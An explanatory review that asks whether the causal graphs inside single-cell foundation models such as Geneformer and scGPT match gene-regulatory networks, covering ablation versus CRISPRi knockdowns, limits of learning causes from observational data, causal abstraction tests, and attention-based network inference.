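# Do the causal graphs inside scientific foundation models match the systems they model?

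## The two graphs and the models in which they are compared

A scientific foundation model is a large neural network that researchers train on broad scientific data, usually by having it predict hidden or later parts of that data, and then reuse for other tasks. Such models exist for cells, proteins and planetary motion. Each model has causal structure, because altering one internal part alters others. The system that produced the training data also has causal structure. Whether these two structures match is a separate question from whether the model predicts well. Most direct work on the match concerns Geneformer and scGPT, two models of single human cells.

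GATA1 is a transcription factor, a protein that binds DNA and raises or lowers the activity of particular genes, its targets. In developing red blood cells, it switches on the gene KLF1. Suppose a network trained on blood cells has one part that is active when GATA1 is active and another that tracks KLF1. If switching off the GATA1 part weakens the KLF1 part, the network contains an arrow from GATA1 to KLF1, as the cell does. The network may have learned this regulation. But the two genes are also active in the same cells, so a network trained to fill in missing genes will learn to use each to predict the other, and may well contain an arrow from KLF1 to GATA1 too.

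Both graphs are directed. The *internal graph* shows which parts of a model change which others when altered, and the *domain graph* shows which things in the studied system, here genes, affect which others. An edge in either graph is a claim about an intervention. In the model, the intervention is an *ablation*, which means switching off a part, running the model again on the same cell, and measuring what changes. In the cell, it is usually a *knockdown*, a laboratory procedure that lowers one gene's activity. Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen distinguishes model-internal from biological causality in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models* (2026).

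### Counts, correlations and knockdowns

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the amount of RNA is the usual measure of how active the gene is. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts each gene's RNA copies in many individual cells, producing a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Many entries are zero, either because the gene was off or because the method missed its few copies. Sequencing destroys the cell, so no cell can be measured twice. The table records only RNA, so researchers have to guess how much GATA1 protein is active from the amount of GATA1 RNA.

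Two genes are coexpressed when their activity levels are statistically associated across cells, which shows up as a correlation between their columns in the table. Regulation often produces such an association, but *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* (Kendiukhov, 2026) lists other causes, namely shared upstream regulators, common responses to the environment, and the mixture of cell types in a sample. For example, if a sample contains both red-cell precursors and T cells, the genes typical of precursors will correlate with one another across the sample, even if none of them acts on another. Correlation is also symmetric, so it doesn't show the direction of any effect.

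CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) lets researchers reduce a gene's expression deliberately instead of waiting for it to change. A short guide RNA directs a disabled form of the Cas9 protein to the chosen gene, where it blocks transcription. In a pooled screen, researchers give different guides to different cells in one culture, then sequence the cells to identify which guide each one received. They can see which genes change expression when GATA1 expression falls by comparing cells that carry a GATA1 guide with cells whose guides target nothing.

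Most of the tests rely on a screen by Replogle and colleagues (2022). In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) reports that it covers more than 640,000 cells of K562, a human leukaemia line, with knockdowns of 2,024 genes. Those genes are roughly a tenth of the protein-coding genes and probably not a representative sample. Kendiukhov's circuit-tracing paper lists the K562 data as the "essential" screen, which suggests genes that cells need in order to grow. Knocking down one of these can make a cell sick in ways that affect many other genes. A companion arm of the screen, in the immortalised retinal cell line RPE1, serves as a check on the K562 results.

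### Direct and total effects

A regulatory edge represents a *direct* effect, such as GATA1 protein binding near KLF1 and altering its transcription with no other gene in between. A knockdown measures a *total* effect, through all routes. After the guide represses GATA1, KLF1 expression falls, then expression of KLF1's own targets falls, and by the time anyone sequences the cells, they have roughly settled into a new steady state.

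A linear sketch shows how far the two can differ. Let $x$ record how far each gene's level has moved from normal, let $u$ record pushes from outside, and let $B_{ij}$ be the direct effect of gene $j$ on gene $i$. At steady state

$$x = Bx + u, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = (I-B)^{-1}u = (I + B + B^2 + \cdots)\,u,$$

provided that the series converges. The graph of direct regulation is $B$. A knockdown reveals, up to a scale factor, one column of $(I-B)^{-1}$, which mixes one-step effects from $B$ with two-step effects from $B^2$ and so on.

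Suppose, with invented numbers, that GATA1 acts on KLF1 with strength 0.8, KLF1 acts on a globin gene with strength 0.5, and GATA1 also acts on the globin gene directly with strength 0.2. The total effect of GATA1 on globin is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Without the direct edge, the total is 0.4, so the screen still shows a response. If the direct edge has strength −0.4, the total is zero, and the screen shows no response even though the edge exists. With clean knockdowns of every gene, one could invert the matrix and recover $B$, but this is unrealistic when only a tenth of the genes are knocked down, the counts are noisy and the effects are not really linear.

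Kendiukhov points out that the outcome of a screen also depends on the susceptibility of the target. Genes with high or highly variable expression pass a statistical test for change more easily, whichever gene the guide hits. A score can therefore predict the outcome rather well without containing any information about pairs of genes. This makes the *gene-level baseline*, a prediction from properties of single genes such as variance, an important comparison in this literature. An edge score that cannot improve on this baseline gives no evidence of regulation in that test. However, failure to predict the screen does not prove that a model contains no regulatory edges, since the edges could be real but buffered.

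### How Geneformer and scGPT represent a cell

Theodoris and colleagues introduced Geneformer in *Nature* in 2023, and Cui and colleagues published scGPT in *Nature Methods* in 2024. Both are transformers, the design behind modern language models, but they process genes instead of words.

Geneformer represents each cell as a ranked list of genes. According to the model card, Hugging Face's *Geneformer*, the developers scale each gene's expression in the cell by its expression across the whole training corpus, then sort the genes. This moves housekeeping genes, which nearly all cells use heavily, down the list, and can move a transcription factor up if its few copies are distinctive. Each gene in the list becomes one token, the unit that the model processes. During training, the developers hide 15 per cent of the genes, and the model predicts them from the rest. The review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome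 Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* (2026) notes that ranking plays down absolute abundance, zero expression and changes that depend on dose. For example, a gene at half its usual level only appears somewhat further down the list.

scGPT keeps the amounts. Each of its tokens combines the identity of a gene with a number for its expression, and training hides the numbers, not the names. The same review describes those numbers as discretised, that is, sorted into bins. In the circuit-tracing paper, however, Kendiukhov reports feeding scGPT continuous log-normalised values. If that pipeline really skips the binning, scGPT was running on inputs in a form unlike those it trained on, and its results there need more caution.

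| | Geneformer V1-10M | Geneformer V2-316M | scGPT whole-human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cells | about 30 million | about 104 million | about 33 million |
| Layers | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Attention heads per layer | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Numbers per token | 256 | 1,152 | 512 |
| Longest input | 2,048 genes | 4,096 genes | 1,200 positions in Kendiukhov's runs |
| What training hides | gene identity | gene identity | expression value |

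Some published descriptions of Geneformer disagree with this table. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes its training objective as next-token prediction, in which a model sees the start of a sequence and predicts what follows. Geneformer was clearly trained by masked prediction instead, in which a model fills gaps in a sequence. The model card describes masking, as do the developers of *scPRINT*, a rival model, who ran Geneformer for comparison. The loading code on Hugging Face also treats Geneformer as a masked model, and in the attention study Kendiukhov loads it through the interface of BERT, a masked language model. The error does not affect the measurements, which come from the model as loaded. It does weaken the preprint's argument that agreement between Geneformer and scGPT is informative partly because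 their training objectives differ, since both models learned by filling gaps.

The preprint and the attention study also misstate the corpus size. Both give 30 million cells while analysing V2-316M, but that figure belongs to the original model, as *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh, Gomez Ortega and colleagues, 2026) also makes clear. V2 trained on more than three times as many cells. If anything, this makes negative findings about V2 a little stronger, since the model had more data to learn regulation from than the two papers report.

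The cells missing from the corpus may matter more. Geneformer's developers excluded malignant cells and immortalised cell lines from the V1 corpus on the grounds that heavy mutation could rewire gene networks, and they describe the V2 corpus as non-cancer. The main knockdown test uses K562, a leukaemia line, and so a kind of cell excluded from training. A poor match between model and screen could come partly from that exclusion, and not only from a failure to learn regulation in ordinary tissue.

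### Attention, the residual stream and features

In both models, each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running total, called the *residual stream*, contains all the information available to later layers.

Part of each update comes from attention, which moves information between genes. An attention head gives gene $i$ a weight for every gene $j$ in the cell,

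$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the head computes from the two tokens. The weights for gene $i$ sum to one, and the head adds to gene $i$ a blend of information from the other genes in those proportions. Since $a_{ij}$ attaches a number to an ordered pair of genes, it is tempting to read it as a regulatory arrow. Researchers average it over heads and cells to get an *edge score*; Kendiukhov does this layer by layer, and the *scPRINT* team did it across all heads. But what the weight records is where the model draws information from while it fills gaps. GATA1 is informative about KLF1, and KLF1 is informative about GATA1.

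The residual stream is harder to read. Single numbers in it seldom correspond to anything recognisable. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions in the stream. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to pull those directions apart. It rewrites a vector $h$ from the stream as

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k,$$

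with thousands of available directions $d_k$ but only a few non-zero activities $z_k$. Each direction is a *feature*. For Geneformer V2-316M, Kendiukhov trained autoencoders with 4,608 directions per layer, of which 32 can be active at once, and labelled each feature by checking its 20 most strongly activating genes against biological databases. The reconstruction is not complete. It accounts for 81.7 per cent of the variance in Geneformer's stream on average and 90.2 per cent in scGPT's, and whatever lies in the remainder is missing from any graph built out of features.

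To find edges between features, Kendiukhov sets one $z_k$ to zero, which in effect subtracts $z_k d_k$ from the stream. Kendiukhov then runs the later layers and encodes their activity again to see which features changed. The procedure covers 200 cells. An edge enters the graph if the average change in the later feature is more than half the standard deviation of that change across cells, and if the change has the same sign as the average in more than 70 per cent of cells.

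Such an edge is a total effect, because every layer between source and target recomputes after the ablation. A knockdown is therefore a fairer comparison than a list of direct targets. The two graphs are harder to compare in other respects. Kendiukhov's edges always run from an earlier layer to a later one, so the graph has no loops, whereas genes regulate one another in loops. The edges also connect features rather than genes. To derive claims about genes, Kendiukhov pairs each of the 15 genes that most activate the source feature with each of the 15 that most activate the target, so one edge yields up to 225 candidate gene pairs.

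### Lists of known biology, and the score for matching them

Nobody has the complete domain graph of a human cell, so researchers compare models with partial lists. Kendiukhov's main reference is TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their targets, because its entries require direct experimental evidence, such as a perturbation or binding experiment. But TRRUST is incomplete. Only 58 per cent of its pairs are labelled as activation or repression, and one test in K562 could use only nine factors with at least four known targets among the genes studied. If a model predicts a true pair that is missing from TRRUST, the prediction counts as an error. Well-studied genes also have more entries, so a score that merely favours them can look more accurate than it is.

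Binding data have the opposite fault. ChIP-seq is an experiment that finds where on the DNA a given protein sits. The ENCODE collection of ChIP-seq data that Kendiukhov uses links 184 factors to 22,076 genes through 1,521,659 pairs, which is 37.5 per cent of all possible pairs. So many are unlikely to be regulatory in any useful sense, because a protein can sit near a gene without changing its activity.

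STRING records associations between proteins, and its links have no direction. Two proteins may work in the same complex even if neither protein's gene regulates the other's. Gene Ontology assigns genes to processes such as DNA repair. A shared term shows that two genes take part in the same process, but any set of strongly coexpressed genes will also tend to share terms. Agreement with STRING or Gene Ontology is therefore evidence that a model has organised biological content, but weak evidence that the arrows in its causal graph are correct.

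The usual score for such comparisons is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on how rare the true cases are, which is convenient but can be misleading. In the main K562 dataset of the attention study, 2.8 per cent of 559,720 gene pairs showed a response to the knockdown. When true cases are that rare, a ranking can have an AUROC of 0.70 even if most of the pairs near the top are false.

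### Who produced the evidence

Most of the direct tests come from a series of 2026 papers by one author, Ihor Kendiukhov. Three have passed peer review. The circuit-tracing paper appeared in *Bioinformatics* in June, and the attention and residual-stream studies appeared in July in *BMC Genomics* and *BMC Bioinformatics*, respectively. The March atlas of sparse-autoencoder features still seems to be a preprint.

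Peer review changed the claims. In the February preprint of the attention study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov suggested that training leaves no recoverable regulatory structure in Geneformer's attention. The claim in the journal version is only that attention scores add nothing to gene-level features for predicting which genes a knockdown changes. That version treats the recovery of known regulatory pairs as a separate task, on which attention does better. Reviewers of the circuit-tracing paper raised the possibility that the internal graph merely reflects coexpression, and Kendiukhov tested for this directly. The published versions are more reliable, although reviewers missed the wrong corpus size.

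Support from other groups is less complete. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, a separate study of scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, also finds biological signals in such features, mixed with technical ones. This is better evidence for the features than for any edges between them. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), also by other authors, uses attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs according to their contribution. Nobody else appears to have repeated Kendiukhov's comparison of ablation edges with knockdowns. Kendiukhov's own papers share much of their data and code, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between laboratories would be. The code is public, and tracing the main K562 graph took 7.5 hours on one laptop, so a replication would need little computing.

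## What training on observations can reveal about causes

Geneformer and scGPT were trained on large cell atlases, not on knockdown experiments. A correlation between two genes in such an atlas is consistent with several causal graphs of the cell, and a model can use it to make predictions without containing any information about which graph is right.

### One correlation, three graphs

Let X and Y be the activities of two genes, each with mean 0 and variance 1 across cells, and let their correlation be 0.8. If the noise is Gaussian, three different systems produce these data:

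- X causes Y, with $Y = 0.8X + e$ and noise of variance 0.36.
- Y causes X, with $X = 0.8Y + e$ and the same noise variance.
- A hidden gene Z of variance 1 causes both, with $X = 0.894Z + e_1$ and $Y = 0.894Z + e_2$, where each noise term has variance 0.2.

The covariance of X and Y is 0.8 in all three systems (in the last, it is the product 0.894 × 0.894). The means, variances and covariance of two jointly Gaussian variables determine their joint distribution, so sequencing more unperturbed cells cannot distinguish the systems.

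A knockdown of X can distinguish the three systems. Lowering X by 2 in every cell lowers Y by 1.6 if X causes Y, and leaves Y unchanged in the other two.

A model can be trained to predict X from Y when X is hidden. The weight that minimises the squared error is the covariance divided by the variance of Y, which is 0.8 in all three systems. For a cell with Y = 2, the model predicts X = 1.6. Ablating Y by replacing it with its average, 0, lowers the prediction to 0. The model therefore has a real internal edge from Y to X, even if X causes Y in the cell and lowering Y there would not change X.

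| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Z causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Y when the model predicts X | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Change in predicted X when an ablation lowers Y by 2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Change in actual X when a knockdown lowers Y by 2 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Change in actual Y when a knockdown lowers X by 2 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained to predict whichever of X and Y is hidden learns a weight of 0.8 in both directions, from Y to X and from X to Y. At most one of these two internal edges matches the domain graph.

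Giving the model more genes helps in some cases. If one gene affects another entirely through a third, the first adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the third. Methods for protein sequences rely on this to remove indirect correlations. But more inputs can also create false edges. Suppose two regulators, A and B, are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and their shared target is $T = A + B + e$, where the noise $e$ has variance 0.25. The best prediction of A is then $0.8(T - B)$, because subtracting B from T leaves A plus noise. This prediction depends on B with weight −0.8, so ablating B changes it, even though neither regulator acts on the other.

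### Shortcuts in masked gene prediction

Real single-cell models do seem to rely on correlated genes. *Genes Are Not Words* (Hacohen, Bingham and colleagues, ICLR 2026) reports that masked training lets models reconstruct a hidden gene from a few closely correlated genes, so they learn less about the overall state of the cell. The paper traces the problem to a masking method borrowed from language modelling. The method hides genes independently of one another, which makes sense only if a hidden gene can't easily be predicted from the others, and co-regulated genes can be. The problem mostly affects rare and transitional cell types.

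CorrMask, the remedy proposed by Hacohen and colleagues, builds a graph of genes from the covariance of their expression and hides correlated genes together, so that the model can't easily predict a hidden gene from its correlated partners. On tissue-specific data, they found that it improved the labelling of under-represented cell types and the prediction of dosage sensitivity, meaning whether a change in a gene's copy number matters. It also matched standard training with as little as a third of the data.

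These gains are in how well the model describes cells. CorrMask doesn't determine the direction of any causal arrow, because it builds its graph from covariance, which is symmetric. It may mask a regulator and its targets together, leaving the model to predict both from more distant genes. The weights on those genes are still correlational. A model trained this way may represent cell types better without its internal graph being any closer to the domain graph.

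### Pearl's hierarchy and what breaks the tie

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorts questions about a system into three levels. The first, association, includes questions such as how active KLF1 is in cells where GATA1 happens to be low, written $P(Y \mid X = x)$. The second, intervention, includes how active KLF1 would be if someone forced GATA1 down, written $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. The third, counterfactuals, concerns particular cases, such as how active KLF1 would have been in a specific cell where both genes were active if GATA1 had been low instead.

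The numbers above show how the last two differ. Suppose X causes Y, and one cell has X = 1 and Y = 1.1. Its noise term must be 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. If X had been −1 in that cell, Y would have been −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, whereas forcing X to −1 in all cells gives an average Y of −0.8. No sequencing experiment measures the same cell at both values of X, so checking the −0.5 requires assumptions in addition to knockdown data.

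The causal hierarchy theorem, by Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard, shows that complete knowledge of the associations is almost always insufficient to answer all questions about interventions, as *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) summarises it. "Almost always" here means that the exceptions are so finely tuned that a randomly chosen system has probability zero of being one. The theorem applies even to a perfect model with unlimited data, so training on more atlases doesn't remove this limit.

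Observations of unperturbed cells can settle some causal questions. In the earlier example, regulators A and B are uncorrelated with each other, but each is correlated with T. If the system has no loops and no effects cancel exactly, T cannot cause either regulator, because it would then be a common cause of A and B or a link between them, and A and B would be correlated. This inference requires a particular pattern among three genes, however, and gene networks do contain loops.

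For a pair such as X and Y, observations alone cannot distinguish the three systems. The most direct solution is to intervene. Lowering X in some cells and Y in others is enough to distinguish them.

Time order provides limited evidence about causes. If X always changes before Y, the change in Y can't have caused the change in X, but a hidden Z could still have caused both by affecting X sooner. Because sequencing destroys the cell, researchers also can't follow one cell over time and can only compare cultures at different times.

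Data from different environments can substitute for an experiment. Suppose that in a second tissue something disturbs X directly and raises its variance to 4, while everything else works as before. If X causes Y, the slope for predicting Y from X stays at 0.8. In the other two systems, the covariance stays at 0.8 while the variance of X quadruples, so the slope falls to 0.2. Richens and Everitt describe a similar case that requires measuring only one variable after the change. If a shift acts on Y and the distribution of X changes in response, Y is a cause of X. It is difficult to know where the shift acted, however, because two tissues differ in thousands of genes at once.

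Assumptions about noise offer another way to find the direction of causation, and Richens and Everitt cite 2008 work by Hoyer and colleagues that uses them. With Gaussian noise, the two directions are indistinguishable. Suppose instead that X is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the noise in Y is +0.6 or −0.6. The variances and correlation are as before, but Y now takes the values 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of ±0.6 that is independent of X. Predicting X from Y with weight 0.8 leaves an error of −0.12 when Y is 1.4 and 0.84 when Y is 0.2, so the error depends on Y. If the true noise is independent of the cause and there is no hidden common cause, only the arrow from X to Y fits. RNA counts are far from Gaussian, which ought to help, but sequencing also misses RNA copies at random. This adds noise after the causal step, where the method assumes there is none.

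### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt, both of Google DeepMind, ask what a system must have learned if it still performs well after its environment changes.

Their *agent* is anything that observes some variables and makes a decision to maximise a utility. A predictor is an agent whose decision is its guess and whose utility is its negative loss. *Regret* is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. They consider *local interventions*, which change one variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, for instance by fixing it at a value or adding a constant. They also allow mixtures of interventions, where, for example, one occurs with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7.

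They prove that for almost all decision tasks of this kind, an agent's optimal policies under every such mixture are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities over all variables upstream of the utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak edges. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

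The proof derives numbers from the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose, with invented figures, that decision 1 beats decision 2 by 2 units on average in the ordinary environment, and that decision 2 wins by an unknown amount under some intervention. The two environments are then mixed, and the share of the intervention is gradually raised. If an optimal agent switches to decision 2 when that share reaches 25 per cent, the unknown amount is 6 units, because 0.75 × 2 = 0.25 × 6. Enough of these switching points determine all the probabilities in the causal model.

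Masked gene prediction meets some of the theorem's conditions. The model's prediction doesn't alter the cell, as the theorem requires, and the best prediction depends on how gene activity is distributed. Each gene is also masked in turn, so together the prediction tasks cover the causes of every gene.

Only the condition on shifts fails. It requires the agent to cope with local interventions on *all* variables in the environment, including unmeasured common causes. Masking does not meet this requirement, because hiding a gene from the model does not change the cell, although Richens and Everitt do count dropping some of an agent's inputs as a local intervention. For X and Y, masking poses only three kinds of task: predict X from Y, predict Y from X, or predict with neither visible. The best predictions use a weight of 0.8 in each of the first two tasks and the average in the third. These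 predictions are the same in all three systems, so a model can have zero regret under every pattern of masking and still contain no information about the direction of the arrow.

A model trained only on natural variation can mispredict the effect of a real knockdown. Suppose Y causes X, and X is 2 below normal. If X fell naturally, the best guess for a hidden Y is −1.6. If a guide RNA forced X down, the best guess is 0, because lowering X has no effect on Y. The model will predict −1.6 in both cases. To do better, it would need an input indicating the intervention, or a way to infer it from the other genes, and it would need to have learned how to use that information.

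Atlases contain natural shifts because their cells come from different tissues and donors. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to a smaller set of shifts to yield some causal knowledge, though they don't prove it. Geneformer may therefore have learned part of the domain graph. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't identify, however strong the incentive.

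Even if every condition held, the theorem would show that the agent had "learned" the domain graph only in the sense that someone could reconstruct it from the agent's behaviour under many shifts. The internal graph might still not match the domain graph, because an agent could behave exactly right while its parts affected one another in a very different arrangement from the cell's.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) are more pessimistic about the whole approach. In *From Observation to Insight*, they argue that interpretability research explains the model and not the world, and that training for prediction leaves a model free to organise its knowledge in any way that predicts well. They therefore want training itself to favour reusable mechanisms. Their evidence is a short list of published cases, and they are arguing for a design of their own. The example with X and Y does support a narrower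 claim, that analysis after training cannot recover the direction of an arrow if neither the data nor the model's built-in assumptions determined it.

### Causal abstraction as a test of correspondence

The theory of *causal abstraction* offers one definition of what it means for an internal graph to match a system. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), researchers have applied the theory to weather patterns, human brains and neural networks. The version below comes from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025).

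Let $L$ be a detailed system, such as a network, and $H$ a simpler causal model. A map $\tau$ translates states of $L$ into states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The two systems correspond if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, one translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model. The two routes have to give the same answer.

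In a *constructive* abstraction, each variable of $H$ has its own group of variables in $L$, and the groups don't overlap. Some variables in $L$ may have no counterpart in $H$, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) puts these in a separate group.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on four inputs, each 0 or 1. The question is whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being matched or unmatched. The simple model computes $B_1$, which is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, then $B_2$ for the other two, and outputs 1 if $B_1 = B_2$. The network has no unit for $B_1$. It has two units that compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and $B_1$ is 1 when these two are equal. Write $a$ for their sum and $b$ for the corresponding sum from the second pair. The network then outputs

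$$y = \max\big(0,\ |a-b| - 0.99(a+b)\big),$$

which translates to an output of 1 if $y$ is 0, and to 0 otherwise. (The 0.99 has to enter with a minus sign for the example to work.)

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $y = 0.01$, which translates to 0. If we swap in the values that the first two hidden units have when the first pair matches, which are zeros, the network gives $y = 0$, which translates to 1. Setting $B_1$ to 1 in the simple model also gives 1, because $B_2$ is already 1. The two results agree for every such swap.

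For genes, the test can take a model as $L$ and the domain graph as $H$, translating the trained model's input for Y to gene Y and its guess for X to gene X. If we lower Y by 2 inside the model and then translate, X falls by 1.6. If we translate first and then lower Y by 2 in the cell, X falls by 1.6 only in the system where Y causes X, and does not change in the other two. The same model, with the same weight, therefore passes the test in one system and fails it in two. Inspecting the model cannot show which of the three systems it is modeling, so the test needs outside knowledge of the domain graph, from knockdowns or from simulated systems with a known mechanism.

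### How easy the test is to pass

Trained networks are seldom organized as neatly as the hand-built one. When Geiger and others trained a network on a version of the same task, they found no groups of individual units that matched the simple model. They did find a match after rotating the space of unit activities, so that each variable of $H$ corresponded to a direction spread over many units. The usual method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the rotation by gradient descent. Researchers score the result by how often the network and the simple model give the same output after corresponding swaps.

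In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if a learned translation can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any network to any algorithm for the network's task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, every input produces a distinct state in each layer, every output can be reached from each layer, the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, and the network solves the task. Since each hidden state belongs to just one input, a flexible enough translation can carry out the algorithm itself by identifying the input, calculating what the algorithm would output after the swap, and putting the network in a state that produces that output.

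Sutter and colleagues' experiments come close to this extreme even without the last assumption. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and a language model must name the recipient. A non-linear translation matched an algorithm for this task to untrained, randomly initialised Pythia models with 100 per cent accuracy. It also fitted Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. By contrast, the accuracy of linear translations in the 410-million-parameter model rose roughly in step with the model's own ability.

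One reply is to restrict the translation. Geiger and colleagues argue that a claim that a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a class of permitted translations, and they suggest judging such claims by generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues provide some support for this, since a translation they tested had low accuracy on names that were not in its training data. They describe their theorem as proving that a perfect translation exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it would generalise to new cases. For a single-cell model, the analogous check would hold out genes as well as cells, and would repeat the search for a translation on an untrained model and on a domain graph with its arrows reversed.

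The problem remains even when the translation is restricted to linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear translation can combine two unrelated directions in a model. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and movement along the other changes the output. Combining them makes the property appear to control the output.

To demonstrate this, researchers chose a rule that English doesn't have, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. They found a translation under which Pythia-1b seemed to follow this rule. The translation needed only a rotation and a linear adjustment of two dimensions.

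Sutter and colleagues' other case is more worrying, because researchers had proposed the feature in good faith. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and a benchmark of interpretability methods suggests that language models may do the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions that appeared to control the carried digit. But ablating them reduced accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Ablating random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average, with a spread of 0.13, so the chosen pair may matter a little, but accuracy hardly depends on it. They caution that other parts of a model can compensate for an ablation, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on these dimensions to carry.

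Researchers disagree about how damaging such cases are. Makelov and colleagues had earlier called similar results illusions because they rely on directions that don't affect the output. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation may also lie partly along such directions. The 2026 paper offers a more practical diagnostic, which compares the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that changes the output. The two line up for a rule that Pythia does follow, that plural subjects take plural verbs, but are at right angles in the parasitic cases.

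This objection applies less directly to Kendiukhov's ablation edges, which do not come from a learned alignment. But the features come from a sparse autoencoder, and Sutter and colleagues speculate that an autoencoder could also merge a separating direction and a steering direction into one feature. If that happened in Geneformer, a feature labelled from its most active genes could alter later layers for reasons unrelated to those genes.

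### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network may pass even a strict test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough for them to enumerate its possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 *circuits*, parts of the network that perfectly reproduce its behaviour when everything else is removed. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 consistent readings of its units as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect ways of locating them in the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

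The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the extra tasks leave less of the network unused. The same effect might help with models such as Geneformer, which must predict thousands of genes, but that is a long extrapolation from networks with a handful of units. Méloux and colleagues say that their toy networks differ drastically from large transformers, but also that anyone who expects the problem to vanish with scale should show why.

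One reply they consider is pragmatic: accept many explanations, so long as each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. This is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model but less useful to a biologist, because two circuits may predict Geneformer's behaviour equally well while only one contains an edge from GATA1 to KLF1. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one in their experiments. They see more promise in stricter criteria, which require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component.

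*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models share an explanation without identifying what that explanation is. The method alters parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour, producing variants that should share its explanation. It then checks whether the internal activity of these variants distinguishes the two models. On the task of naming the recipient, average agreement was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family of language models, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two families. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the families solve the task differently.

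The same comparison would be possible for Geneformer and scGPT. A high score would suggest that they fill in missing genes by a similar computation, but two models trained on similar atlases could share that computation because they learned the same correlations.

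## Attention compared with coexpression and lists of known regulation

The simplest way to get a gene network out of Geneformer or scGPT is to treat each attention weight as a possible regulatory link between two genes. Researchers then compare these links with a list of known regulation and check whether they match it better than coexpression does.

### From attention weights to a gene network

Geneformer V2-316M produces 324 tables of attention weights for each cell, one per head. Kendiukhov averages these layer by layer to get one edge score per ordered pair of genes in each layer, which is about 4 million scores for 2,000 genes. Researchers can rank all the pairs, or keep only the best-scoring targets of each gene and treat the result as a network.

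According to Kendiukhov, the original Geneformer and scGPT papers presented this kind of network inference as a key application, and later studies used the scores as stand-ins for regulation without rigorous validation.

How well attention scores match TRRUST depends heavily on the layer. In 497 human brain cells, scores averaged over all layers of V2-316M had an AUROC of 0.543 against TRRUST, while layer 13 alone reached 0.694 and layer 6 only 0.513 (counting from 0). Single heads, tested in K562 leukaemia cells, ranged from 0.34 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.58. Choosing the best layer or head by its agreement with TRRUST and then reporting that same agreement will overstate how well attention matches TRRUST.

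Attention weights also don't show what information a head moves. Kendiukhov tried scoring each pair of genes by the similarity between the blends of information they receive. This did worse against TRRUST, with a best AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.718 for raw attention and 0.638 for correlation on the same genes. This may be because two genes can receive similar blends without either receiving information from the other.

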